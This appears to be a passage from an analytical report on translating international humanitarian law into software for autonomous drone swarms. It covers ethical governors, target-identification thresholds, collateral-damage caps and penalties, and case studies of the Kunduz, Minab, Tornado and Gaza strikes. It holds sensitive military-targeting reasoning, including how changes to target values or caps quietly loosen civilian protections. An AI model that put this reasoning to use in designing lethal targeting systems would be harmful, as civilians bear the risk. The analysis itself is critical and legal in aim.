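2. It evaluates every active forbidding constraint. If any of them applies, it suppresses the attack.
3. It evaluates the obligating constraints, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it suppresses the attack.
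4. It searches for a weapon and release position that keep civilian harm within a limit set by the target's military importance, and suppresses the attack if there isn't one.

After a suppression, the governor reports which constraint was responsible, so that the robot or a human can make another plan.

The third step departs from the weapon-target formula, in which any target with a positive value is open to attack unless something rules it out. Under the governor, an attack also requires an order that calls for it. This gives less protection when the order is broad, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged," which could cover many trucks.

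Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the prototype in simulation, with an uncrewed aircraft programmed to attack every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could stop it. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, and settled on one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A hard constraint protected the hospital, but the governor could accept harm to the people in the taxi if the target was important enough.

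These runs show that the logic gives the intended answer when given correct facts, but not that a drone could establish those facts over a real town. Arkin and colleagues list accurate target discrimination as a major assumption of their work.

The governor was designed for one robot. In a swarm, it also matters when the governor is applied. Suppose the radar is in the open and worth 13, but truck B is beside the clinic. If the swarm allocates first, it sends one drone each to the radar, B and C, and the governor then stops the attack on B. The expected value destroyed is 11. If the swarm removes B before the bidding, the spare drone joins the attack on the radar and the expected value rises to 14.12. The clinic is equally safe in both cases. A commander would prefer the early check, but the late check is still necessary because trucks can move after the allocation.

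### Checking a mission order before launch

While the governor examines each proposed attack in flight, Brutzman and Blais, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, and their co-authors check the whole mission order on the ground, while people can still correct it. They write a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area or taking a sample. Each goal has three exits. The robot takes the first if it succeeds, the second if it fails beyond recovery, and the third if it detects that continuing would breach a constraint. The third exit is separate from failure because it often leads to a different next goal, and it can require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

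Software translates the chart into formal logic and tests it. The tests can establish that the vehicles are able to carry out their goals, that no vehicle breaks a constraint on any path through the mission, and that at least one path might achieve the goals. The last test is useful because a mission in which no vehicle takes off would satisfy every constraint without achieving the goals.

Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only what is in the file. The software accepts as true any entry stating that a given vehicle can identify an imminent breach of a given constraint, so if a planner wrongly records that a drone can recognise hospitals, the mission will still pass. The model also does not define what counts as a hospital, or as too close to one.

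They also report a problem with OWL, the logical language they use, which treats missing information as unknown instead of false. If a rule requires some vehicle to be able to recognise each constraint, and the planner forgets to name that vehicle, the software may infer that an unnamed one exists instead of reporting an error. They are exploring an alternative that would avoid this. No-strike lists have the opposite weakness, because software that relies on a list alone treats an unlisted building as unprotected, even if nobody has ever looked at it.

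### Kunduz, where the crew had no list

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The hospital was on the US no-strike list. General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November, and US Central Command released a fuller report in April 2016.

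By Campbell's account, the crew had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. Equipment then failed and cut off the aircraft's electronic messages. The crew had coordinates for the intended target, an Afghan intelligence headquarters. But they had moved to a more distant orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and from there the coordinates led their sights to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. They chose the nearest large building that fitted the description they had, which was the hospital. When they returned to the original orbit, the sights lined up with the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the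 coordinates matched an entry.

Software would probably have done better than the staff at Bagram, because a computer can easily compare two sets of coordinates and never skips an entry. Without a loaded list, though, it would have done no better than the crew, because no target would have been prohibited. Loading errors happen, as in the first Golden Horde test. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring a loaded, up-to-date list before any attack.

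The position error also carries over. If jamming shifts a swarm's estimate of its position by 300 metres, every boundary in its memory shifts by the same amount, and a 100-metre buffer is too small to compensate. Drones that share the estimate will all make the same error. MSF staff telephoned military contacts during the attack, which lasted about half an hour, but the calls did not stop it in time. If the attacker had been a swarm with no communications link, even a faster response at headquarters would have made no difference.

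### Minab, where the record was out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air Force Times reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the toll at 175 or more. The building had once been part of the naval base next door. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

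A military investigation's preliminary finding was that the United States was responsible for the strike. People briefed on the findings told The New York Times, for *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two sources gave CNN the same account. Just Security recounts that the data still labelled the building as part of the base and that the officers reportedly did not check it against current imagery. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a further CNN report, in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software had contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". The findings were still unreleased then,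 so the public account rests largely on unnamed officials.

A no-strike list would have protected the school only if it included the school and somebody noticed that another database recorded the same building as military. Boundaries have the same weakness. If a planner uses an old outline of a base to draw a permitted area that includes the school, the swarm can attack the school while obeying the boundary. However, a Tomahawk flies to the coordinates it is given, whereas a swarm looking for radars would need a sensor match before it attacked, so an old label would not be enough to make it strike a school, although a false match might.

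If CNN's sources are right, the warnings worked as a soft constraint on the staff, and time pressure outweighed them. A hard constraint would block every target whose record had passed a certain age until someone rechecked it. That would have stopped this strike, but it would also have delayed many valid ones on the first day of a war, when commanders would be most tempted to switch the rule off. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. On that view, keeping the data current is itself one of those precautions.

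People carried out both attacks, so neither case supports relying on a human at the end of the process to catch what a list misses. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point about AI that recommends targets. One of them, the researcher Anna Mysyshyn, said that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

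### A drone that chose inside a human-drawn map

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone chose and hit a target by itself, though it depended on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarizes Amir's article in Ukrainian, adds that the drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and started the exercise, and a pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene.

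Scaleout, the company behind the software, describes the ranking as a weighted score with criteria that users can set for each mission. Its account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), names a different aircraft from the press reports and lists launcher, command and radar vehicles as the targets, so it may describe another flight. In that account, the drone located objects with an error of 0.5% to 5% from a single camera image, and to within one or two metres after averaging over many images. If the percentage refers to distance, an object a kilometre away could at first appear up to 50 metres from its true position, which is enough to put it on the wrong side of a nearby boundary.

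If Scaleout's drone loses sight of a target, it also flies to the target's last known position and resumes the pursuit when it finds the target again. A targeted vehicle could cross a boundary in the meantime, so this feature needs the repeated check described above.

Inside the map, the score only ranks objects, so one always comes first, even if none is worth attacking. This does little harm on a test range, where the organisers control what is there, but they have no such control in a city. Meduza (2026), citing The New York Times, reports on a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. An operator is believed to send such drones towards a place like a petrol station, where the drone uses its training to pick the final object, such as a propane tank. A boundary around the petrol station would keep the drone from attacking the houses across the road,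 but it would not protect people refuelling their cars inside it.

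## Engagement criteria as profiles and thresholds

Inside a boundary, people depend on the drones' description of what counts as a target. For example, an order to engage only positively identified enemy air defences combines a legal category, a way of recognising its members, and a required level of certainty. Software has to handle each separately.

The category "enemy air defences" covers the radars, launchers and command vehicles that help the enemy shoot down aircraft, but not a weather radar or a friendly radar of the same make. No sensor can measure membership of that category, so a drone can only compare readings, such as the pulse pattern of a radio emission or the outline and heat of a vehicle, with the target profile. Matching software gives each object a score s between 0 and 1 for how well its readings fit the profile. The requirement "positively identified" becomes a threshold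 τ, and an object enters the pool of possible targets only if s ≥ τ.

Raising the threshold corrects only some errors. An inflatable launcher built to match the profile will pass at almost any threshold, because the profile's features don't distinguish it from a real one. If the approved category is too wide, the swarm can identify every object correctly and still attack things the commander wanted to spare.

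A threshold also prevents a target's value from affecting whether an object counts as identified. Suppose a blurred object has a 30% chance of being a radar worth 20, and a drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying it. The expected gain is 20 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.6, more than the 3.2 from the clearly visible truck in the earlier example. Without a threshold, the swarm would choose the blurred object over the truck, even though it is probably not a radar. A threshold of 0.9 excludes the object however much a radar is worth, provided the identification score is a sound estimate of the probability.

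### How much certainty the order demands

The law does not specify a value for τ. In the national manuals that Sari compares, Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one, France and Spain demand reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a number, a probability above 50%. Under the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, but many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

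Sari thinks it is a mistake to search for one fixed level of certainty, since the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the risk from misidentification. A programmer could follow this advice by giving each type of target its own threshold, perhaps 0.85 for a radar that is guiding missiles and 0.98 for a truck. But importance would then count twice, because an officer who decides that radars matter more has a reason both to raise their value and to lower their threshold. The swarm would then accept less certain identifications for the type of target it attacks first.

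### A radar hunter and an imagined bomb

Sari describes two configurations, modelled on the Israeli Harpy and SPICE-250, to show how much of the checking a weapon can take over. Sari divides the checking into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and individuation (establishing that this particular object is the one to attack).

In the Harpy configuration, people complete the legal task before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble the library of signatures and set how certain a match must be. The weapon performs the other three tasks, wholly or partly, as it searches its area and matches emissions to the library. If the selected radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack.

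Sari gives two reasons why the machine's share stays modest. The hostile emission the weapon detects also defines the category, so a match applies the operator's decision directly. The weapon also attacks as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track an object over time. The first reason depends on how well the library distinguishes hostile emissions from others. If both armies bought the same model of radar, or a neutral neighbour operates one near the border, the emission may identify the model but not its owner.

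Rafael's SPICE-250 guided bomb compares its camera view with features of a target type that it learned beforehand. In standard use, an operator assigns each bomb a particular target. Rafael has said that users' policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another, and that automatic selection of a secondary target might be added in the future. Sari's configuration goes further than the real weapon by assuming a system that searches an area for several types of target whose positions were unknown at launch, ranks the ones it finds and divides its attack among them.

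| | Harpy configuration | SPICE-250 configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Approved categories | Hostile air-defence radars | Several, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery |
| What people set before launch | Signature library and required certainty | Target profiles, required certainty and criteria for ranking |
| What the weapon matches | Radar emissions | Camera images |
| What follows a match | It dives at once | It ranks the objects, divides the attack, tracks each chosen object and confirms the match before striking |

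The imagined system resembles a drone swarm with a table of target values, and it can make more errors. A camera registers a vehicle's shape, which is only a proxy for the function that makes the vehicle a military objective. A mistaken match also gives the target the wrong value. If the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it puts the bus at the top of the ranking.

The system may also confuse the chosen object with another between detection and strike. If two vehicles pass under a bridge and the tracker mixes them up when they come out, a final check may confirm only that the new object is of a permitted type. Sari also points out that a system that adjusts its own profiles or thresholds as it learns may be rewriting the legal description people gave it instead of applying it. In both configurations the weapon singles out the specific target after launch, so Sari concludes that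 an operator cannot complete the legal duty of verification at activation.

### The same threshold on a busier road

Even a good detector can accept many civilian objects if enough of them are around. Suppose an area contains 20 military vehicles and 200 civilian trucks, and the detector's threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the trucks. It then accepts 19 military vehicles and 4 trucks, so about 17% of the accepted objects are civilian.

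The general relation is:

accepted civilian ÷ accepted military = (f ÷ h) × (C ÷ M)

Here h is the share of military vehicles that the detector accepts, f is the share of civilian trucks it accepts, and M and C are the numbers of each in the area. The threshold affects only h and f, and the ratio C ÷ M depends on the place and time of day.

| Where the detector works | Military vehicles | Civilian trucks | Accepted | Civilian share |
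|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 190 military, 4 civilian | 2% |
| Area in the example | 20 | 200 | 19 military, 4 civilian | 17% |
| Busy main road | 20 | 1,000 | 19 military, 20 civilian | 51% |

The share of accepted objects that are military depends on where the detector is used as well as on the detector itself. With the same profile and threshold, it is 98% in the test area and 49% on the main road. If nothing else were known about an accepted object, Norway's standard would allow an attack on it in the test area but not on the main road. The legal standard concerns the probability that an accepted object is a lawful target, whereas h is the probability that a lawful target is accepted.

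The detector would have to accept only 0.4% of trucks, instead of 2%, to bring the civilian share on the main road back down to 17% while still accepting 95% of the military vehicles. But a stricter threshold would usually reduce both acceptance rates. If the detector accepted 80% of military vehicles and 0.5% of trucks, it would accept 16 military vehicles and 5 trucks on the main road. It would miss four military vehicles instead of one, and 24% of the accepted objects would still be civilian. Planners could set a separate threshold for each area, but they would need an estimate of civilian traffic there, and an evacuation could make that estimate useless within an hour.

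Destroying targets also changes the mix of objects left in the area. If the swarm destroys all 23 accepted objects in the first area, one military vehicle and 196 trucks remain. If errors are independent between searches, a second search will accept about one military vehicle and four trucks, so roughly 80% of the newly accepted objects will be civilian. This figure is too high for trucks that stayed in the area, because a truck the detector has already rejected will probably look much the same the second time. The same reasoning does not apply to trucks that have just arrived. A limit on the number of attacks or on the search time would reduce this danger, but a higher target value would not.

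Requiring two drones to agree would help if their errors were independent. The share of trucks accepted would fall from 2% to 0.04%, and that of military vehicles only from 95% to about 90%. But two drones with the same camera and the same profile will often mistake the same truck for a launcher. Sharing information spreads that mistake through the swarm unless some drones have a different kind of sensor or a different view.

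### Writing rules of engagement as code

Target profiles describe objects, but rules of engagement also depend on circumstances and people's actions. Several researchers have tried to write such rules in a form a computer can execute.

Santos, de la Fuente Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Representing multi-national rules of engagement using ontologies and rules as constraints*, encoded the San Remo rules in a program that applies them to possible courses of action. The rules come from a handbook that the International Institute of Humanitarian Law wrote partly for military courses and for countries without their own doctrine. The program uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. Santos and colleagues note that rules of engagement vary between countries and usually appear in manuals that need interpretation. Whoever encodes a rule therefore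 has to choose one interpretation, and a coalition's swarm might need several.

An earlier tool, ROE3, kept the rules of engagement separate from the tactics and used them to limit the choices open to simulated fighters (Evertsz, Ritter and colleagues, 2007, *Modeling rules of engagement in computer generated forces*). An analyst can combine the same tactics with different sets of rules and test each set for bad results before real troops have to follow it. The same method would suit a swarm's parameters, although a simulation can reveal only the problems that its scenarios contain.

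Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, lists actual rules. Sanders, a US naval officer, designed a unit that returns "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait". Missile defence allows so little time that people keep only the power to override it. The thesis proposes ten policies, each beginning with "shoot if", and many of them are thresholds:

- Three sources have supplied data on the incoming missile, or two have and an authorised operator accepts the shortfall.
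- The interceptor has at least an 80% chance of success.
- The engagement will take place a set distance, such as 300 miles, outside foreign airspace other than the enemy's.
- Someone has updated the system's knowledge base within the past 10 days.

The last rule resembles the age limit that might have stopped the Minab strike, but it applies to the whole database, so a database updated yesterday can still contain a ten-year-old record of a school.

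Other policies assume there is already a way to tell a threat from a harmless launch. One has the system shoot if it can identify a threat, without specifying how. In the sample rules, data from three sources leads directly to "Shoot", so on its own that rule would make the system fire at anything three sensors could track. The policies only make sense together, and Sanders leaves the question of how the system should resolve conflicts between them to later work.

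*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a planner write a mission plan in the usual military format and add clauses that software can execute, and that a legal officer review the result. The paper describes this as applying the commander's judgement to every engagement at the system's speed. That is fair for situations the planner foresaw, but in others the software applies wording written for a different case. The paper illustrates its mission plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a separate paper.

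Sanders writes that rules of engagement always recognise the right of self-defence, yet none of the ten policies encodes self-defence, hostile intent or surrender. All three depend on what someone's conduct means, which an object's profile doesn't contain.

Hostile intent is hard to identify because the same movement can have different purposes. According to *Internet Attacks*, a paper on rules of engagement for computer warfare, a threat conveyed by moving troops or weapons does not amount to hostile intent. A drone can measure a column's speed and direction, but these readings do not show whether the column is attacking, exercising or going home. A swarm with no communications link will probably depend on a declaration before launch that the force is hostile, so that the force's status alone is enough to permit engagement.

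*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) offers a rule for surrender: if a target complies with a demand to surrender, the weapon keeps tracking it but does not attack. A computer could apply this rule if it had the right inputs, but the weapon would have to issue a demand that people could hear and understand, and it would need a profile of what counts as compliance. The rule would not cover soldiers who climb out of a truck and wave a white shirt before any demand is made. A radar crew can stop a Harpy's attack by switching off the radar, whether the crew is surrendering or is hiding and intends to switch it on again.

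The same list includes a self-defence rule, under which a weapon that senses hostile action attacks the aggressor or the aggressor's supporting structures. Most of the difficulty is in sensing hostile action. Air defence engineers have dealt with this by reducing hostile conduct to a profile, so that an object with a certain flight path counts as an attack.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

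In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence, including at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its computer identified these by their flight profile and other characteristics, including no reply from a transponder that identifies friendly aircraft.

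When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the air defence crew's screen showed one coming directly towards them. They queried the aircraft's transponder, received no reply and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The legal category was sound, since a battery may shoot down a missile that is about to hit it. But the features used to identify such a missile were very broad because they drew on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, the computer might miss a weapon that Iraq had acquired secretly. But broad criteria were especially dangerous on a route that friendly aircraft used to return to base, because more of those aircraft could match them, just as a fixed threshold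 wrongly accepts more civilians as targets on a busy road.

The American account, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributes the misidentification to the transponder failure. The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the attack, and thought the most likely cause of the transponder failure was a power failure that gave the crew no warning. But Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the attack had no single cause and listed the wide criteria and the rules of engagement among the contributing factors. The criteria counted a missing reply towards a hostile classification, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends no reply, just like an enemy missile. A similar rule would be even weaker on the ground, since none of the 200 civilian trucks in the example would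 carry a military transponder.

The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence reports that the inquiry thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. A swarm cut off by jamming would also lack the wider picture and would have only the codes and data it received before launch.

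The crew made the decision to fire, but this human check did not correct the criteria. They had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction, and concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

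If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A designer could build in this delay by requiring a match to last for a set time before the system may attack. The delay could be fatal for a battery facing a real missile, but a drone looking for trucks can usually circle and check again, though this uses some fuel and the target may get away.

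## Collateral limits as costs, caps and refusals

A drone may correctly identify a radar outside every forbidden area, but a family may live next door. Attacking the radar may still be lawful, but Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, prohibits the attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. This proportionality rule is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty.

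Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, note that the law has no accepted definition of "excessive", and that comparing civilian and military deaths doesn't provide one. The greater the expected advantage, the more harm the law tolerates. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. If an attacker reasonably expected five civilian deaths but 15 people died, the attack did not break the rule as long as five was not excessive. The ICRC adds that expected harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, and that a speculative advantage does not count.

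A collateral limit in an order might prohibit any strike that puts more than one civilian life at risk. The limit stays the same whether the target is a missile launcher or an empty truck, so a strike can be within the limit and still be unlawful. A strike above the limit can also be lawful, because a government may set the limit lower than the law requires.

### How staffs estimate civilian harm

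The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by newer editions, describes the US procedure. An analyst works through up to five levels. In the early levels, the analyst checks whether anything civilian lies within the distance at which a given weapon could do harm. In later ones, the analyst considers other weapons or delivery methods that would reduce the danger. If the analyst still cannot rule out harm, the fifth level is to estimate the number of casualties using tables of population density.

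Staff then compare that estimate with a cut-off value in the rules of engagement. *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) reports that in the American air war against Islamic State, a value of zero meant a target that forces could hit with no chance of killing civilians, such as a machine-gun position. Under the 2015 instruction, an estimate above the cut-off made the target "sensitive", which sent it to a separate review but did not forbid the strike. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the whole method as a policy tool for deciding how senior the approving commander must be. That commander still has to weigh the harm against the advantage. The French military's doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise calls its method a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework.

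A swarm that has lost its link cannot refer a strike to a more senior commander, so whoever prepares its parameters has to replace the approval threshold with another rule. The collateral damage estimate also has gaps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that it assumes weapons work as designed and leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. A drone above the target might see an approaching car that planners could not have known about, but it could not see who was indoors and would need the same tables of averages to estimate that.

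The estimates may also be wrong in a consistent direction. Defense Daily reports on a study that urged the Pentagon to recalibrate its method in case it systematically predicts too much or too little harm. If a swarm's estimates were half the true figure, a limit of 0.2 expected deaths would allow 0.4 on every strike by every drone. Other countries' forces could share the error, because schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands teach the same five levels from the same material, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The course ends with an introduction to software that automates the estimate.

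Sources disagree about whether there should be a cut-off at all. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and that officials consider the estimation process rigorous without it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that having a number forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. An autonomous swarm would reopen that discussion, because software that estimates casualties needs something to compare the estimate with.

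### A price for each expected death

One option is to treat civilian harm as a cost:

bid = value × kill probability − weight × expected civilian harm

For example, a drone might have a 0.6 chance of destroying a radar worth 10. One person lives next door, is home half the time and would certainly die if home during the attack, so the expected harm is 0.5 deaths. The weight on expected deaths is 13, so one expected death cancels out the certain destruction of a target worth 13. The bid is 10 × 0.6 − 13 × 0.5 = −0.5. The drone abstains because holding back scores zero, which is higher.

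The staff then raise the radar's value to 14 because the enemy has started using radars of this type to guide missiles. The bid becomes 8.4 − 6.5 = +1.9, and the drone attacks. The change of priority has weakened the civilian safeguard, as it did with the penalty meant to protect the clinic.

Rearranging the formula shows by how much. The drone attacks when:

expected civilian harm < value × kill probability ÷ weight

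For a target with a value of 10, the drone accepts up to 0.46 expected deaths, and for one with a value of 14, it accepts up to 0.65. The penalty on expected deaths therefore works as a limit that rises with the target's value. The limit on civilian harm in Arkin's ethical governor also rose with the target's military importance.

The law also tolerates more harm for a greater advantage, so this is not a mistake in itself. But people change target values for other reasons. In the earlier example, raising the radar's value from 13 to 14 sent a second drone to it. An officer might make that change only to improve the odds of destroying the radar, without meaning to put the people living near every such radar at greater risk. Doubling all the target values, which made no difference when the formula contained only targets, would now raise the accepted harm everywhere. An engineer can also raise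 the accepted harm by revising the kill probability. With the value still at 10, a change from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the bid from −0.5 to +0.5.

Staff could avoid some of this by keeping two numbers for each type of target, one for allocating drones and one for weighing civilian harm. They would then have to explain any difference between the two, which might be a useful discipline.

One advantage of a collateral penalty over a simple limit is that it also discourages sending extra drones. With the radar valued at 14, a second drone would add only 3.36 to the expected damage. If it added as much risk to the neighbour as the first, its bid would be −3.14 and it would not be assigned.

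### A cap on each strike

A cap of 0.2 expected deaths would rule out the attack at either value, and even if the radar were worth 1,000, so officers can change priorities without affecting the neighbour's protection. But a cap doesn't test whether the harm is proportionate to the target's value. It would allow a strike on an almost worthless truck with 0.2 expected deaths, so the swarm would also need a penalty for expected harm or some other test.

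Very different risks can also have the same expected harm. A one-in-five chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 20 both come to 0.2 expected deaths. A cap on expected harm would therefore permit both or rule out both, though a commander who would accept the first might refuse the second.

The larger weakness is that the swarm checks each strike separately. With a cap of 0.2 expected civilian deaths per strike, ten strikes at the cap add up to 2.0 expected deaths. If each strike has a one-in-five chance of killing one civilian, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one civilian dies is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The most expected harm the order allows is the cap multiplied by the number of strikes, so a commander who launches twice as many drones may double it under the same order. Splitting an attack has a similar effect, because the swarm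 would reject one strike with an expected harm of 0.4 but allow two smaller strikes on the same target at 0.2 each.

A limit on total expected deaths would close this gap. With a limit of 1.0, the swarm could make only five strikes at the cap. The drones would have to keep a shared count, and choosing the strikes would become harder. Suppose the total limit is 1.0 but single strikes have no cap. One target would add 8 to the utility at an expected harm of 1.0, while five others would add 7 each at 0.2 each. An auction that accepts the highest gain first would choose the first target and reach the limit, missing the total of 35 available from the other five. The auction would no longer guarantee at least half the best score, though a commander might well accept that in return for a firm limit on the total.

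### The limit of 20 in Gaza

Published accounts of Israeli air strikes in Gaza describe people, rather than a swarm, applying one number to many strikes. The details that follow come from a December 2024 New York Times investigation that other outlets relayed. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the Times reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials.

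AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that after the Hamas-led attack on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes on a wide range of targets, even if a strike risked killing up to 20 civilians. The earlier limits had ranged from zero to five, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024). Officers could now attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, rather than having to wait until the fighters were alone outside. The limit was no lower for less important targets within the range it covered.

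Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* adds that the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians it could put at risk, and approved some strikes that endangered up to 100. Without a daily limit, the total allowed under a limit of 20 per strike grew with the number of strikes, so officers could put 200 people at risk in ten strikes and 2,000 in a hundred. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the military halved the limit for low-level targets from November 2023. It also reports that officers estimated the number of civilians present with a crude statistical model based on phone use, so even strict compliance with the limit depended on a doubtful count.

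Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the monitoring group had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count cannot show how many of these deaths resulted from the new limit, because some strikes may have had separate approval and others may have killed more people than officers expected.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the Israeli military replied in a 700-word statement. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". The Forward reports that it also said Hamas embeds itself among civilians.

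The legal question is whether officers still weighed the proportionality of each strike below the limit. If they did, and the limit only determined who could approve a strike, it worked like the American cut-off, but if they treated 20 as permission, it replaced the proportionality judgement. It is hard for outsiders to know which happened in a given strike. There would be less doubt with a swarm, because a cap with no other test permits every strike below it.

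### Refusal when civilians are detected

The strictest encoding needs no exchange rate between civilian harm and target value. If a drone detects a civilian near the target, it does not attack, whatever the target's value. This rule works only when the drones detect the civilians. Suppose civilians are near 25 of 100 targets and the drones detect them at 20. The swarm refuses those 20 and attacks the other 80, including five with civilians nearby. The rule prevents most of the harm in this example, but civilians can still die under a "no civilians" order.

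Refusal also prevents many strikes. In American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen, where humans made the decisions, PBS reports that the number of strikes fell sharply after the government required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. One would expect such a rule to reduce strikes, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the whole decline. An enemy who learned of such a rule would also have a reason to park launchers beside apartment buildings.

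The proportionality rule covers civilian property too, and refusing to damage any of it would rule out far more attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list power lines that supply civilians as protected objects, whatever their size. A swarm that refused to attack whenever it might damage a power line, a wall or a parked car could attack few targets in a town.

| Encoding | Radar worth 10, expected harm 0.5 | Radar worth 14, expected harm 0.5 | What loosens it |
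|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 13 per expected death | Hold back | Attack | A higher target value or kill probability, a lower price, or a lower estimate of harm |
| Cap of 0.2 per strike | Hold back | Hold back | A higher cap or a lower estimate of harm |
| Refusal on detection | Hold back if the drone notices the neighbour | Hold back if the drone notices the neighbour | A sensor that misses more people, or a stricter test of what counts as a detection |

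### A proposal to build the law into the software

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) proposes putting all the legal tests of targeting into one AI system. The first part of the system, which may use neural networks, lists the possible attacks, estimates the probabilities of each attack's results, and scores those results for military advantage and civilian harm. The second part applies explicit rules to the scores, so that a person can see which test an attack failed. An attack has to meet the commander's goals, comply with weapons treaties and pass three tests about civilian harm. The system then ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

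The proportionality test is a ratio:

expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ limit

If the advantage is the target's value times the kill probability, limiting the ratio of collateral harm to advantage is almost the same rule as subtracting a weighted penalty for that harm. A penalty weight of 13 corresponds to a limit of 1/13, or about 0.077. When the radar is worth 10, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 6 = 0.083, so the strike fails the test. When the radar is worth 14, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 8.4 = 0.060, so the strike passes. A change of priority can therefore loosen the test, even if the test is called "proportionality".

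Kwik and colleagues suggest that people label possible results with numbers for each thing at stake, such as military advantage or civilian lives. Software would learn from those labels to score new results, so the military advantage would not come from a table of target values. This would separate the legal test from the allocation of drones, but it would also leave much of the judgement to the people who write the labels. They would be scoring imagined or past attacks, possibly years before a commander used the system. The limit itself would still need a number, which the proposal does not include.

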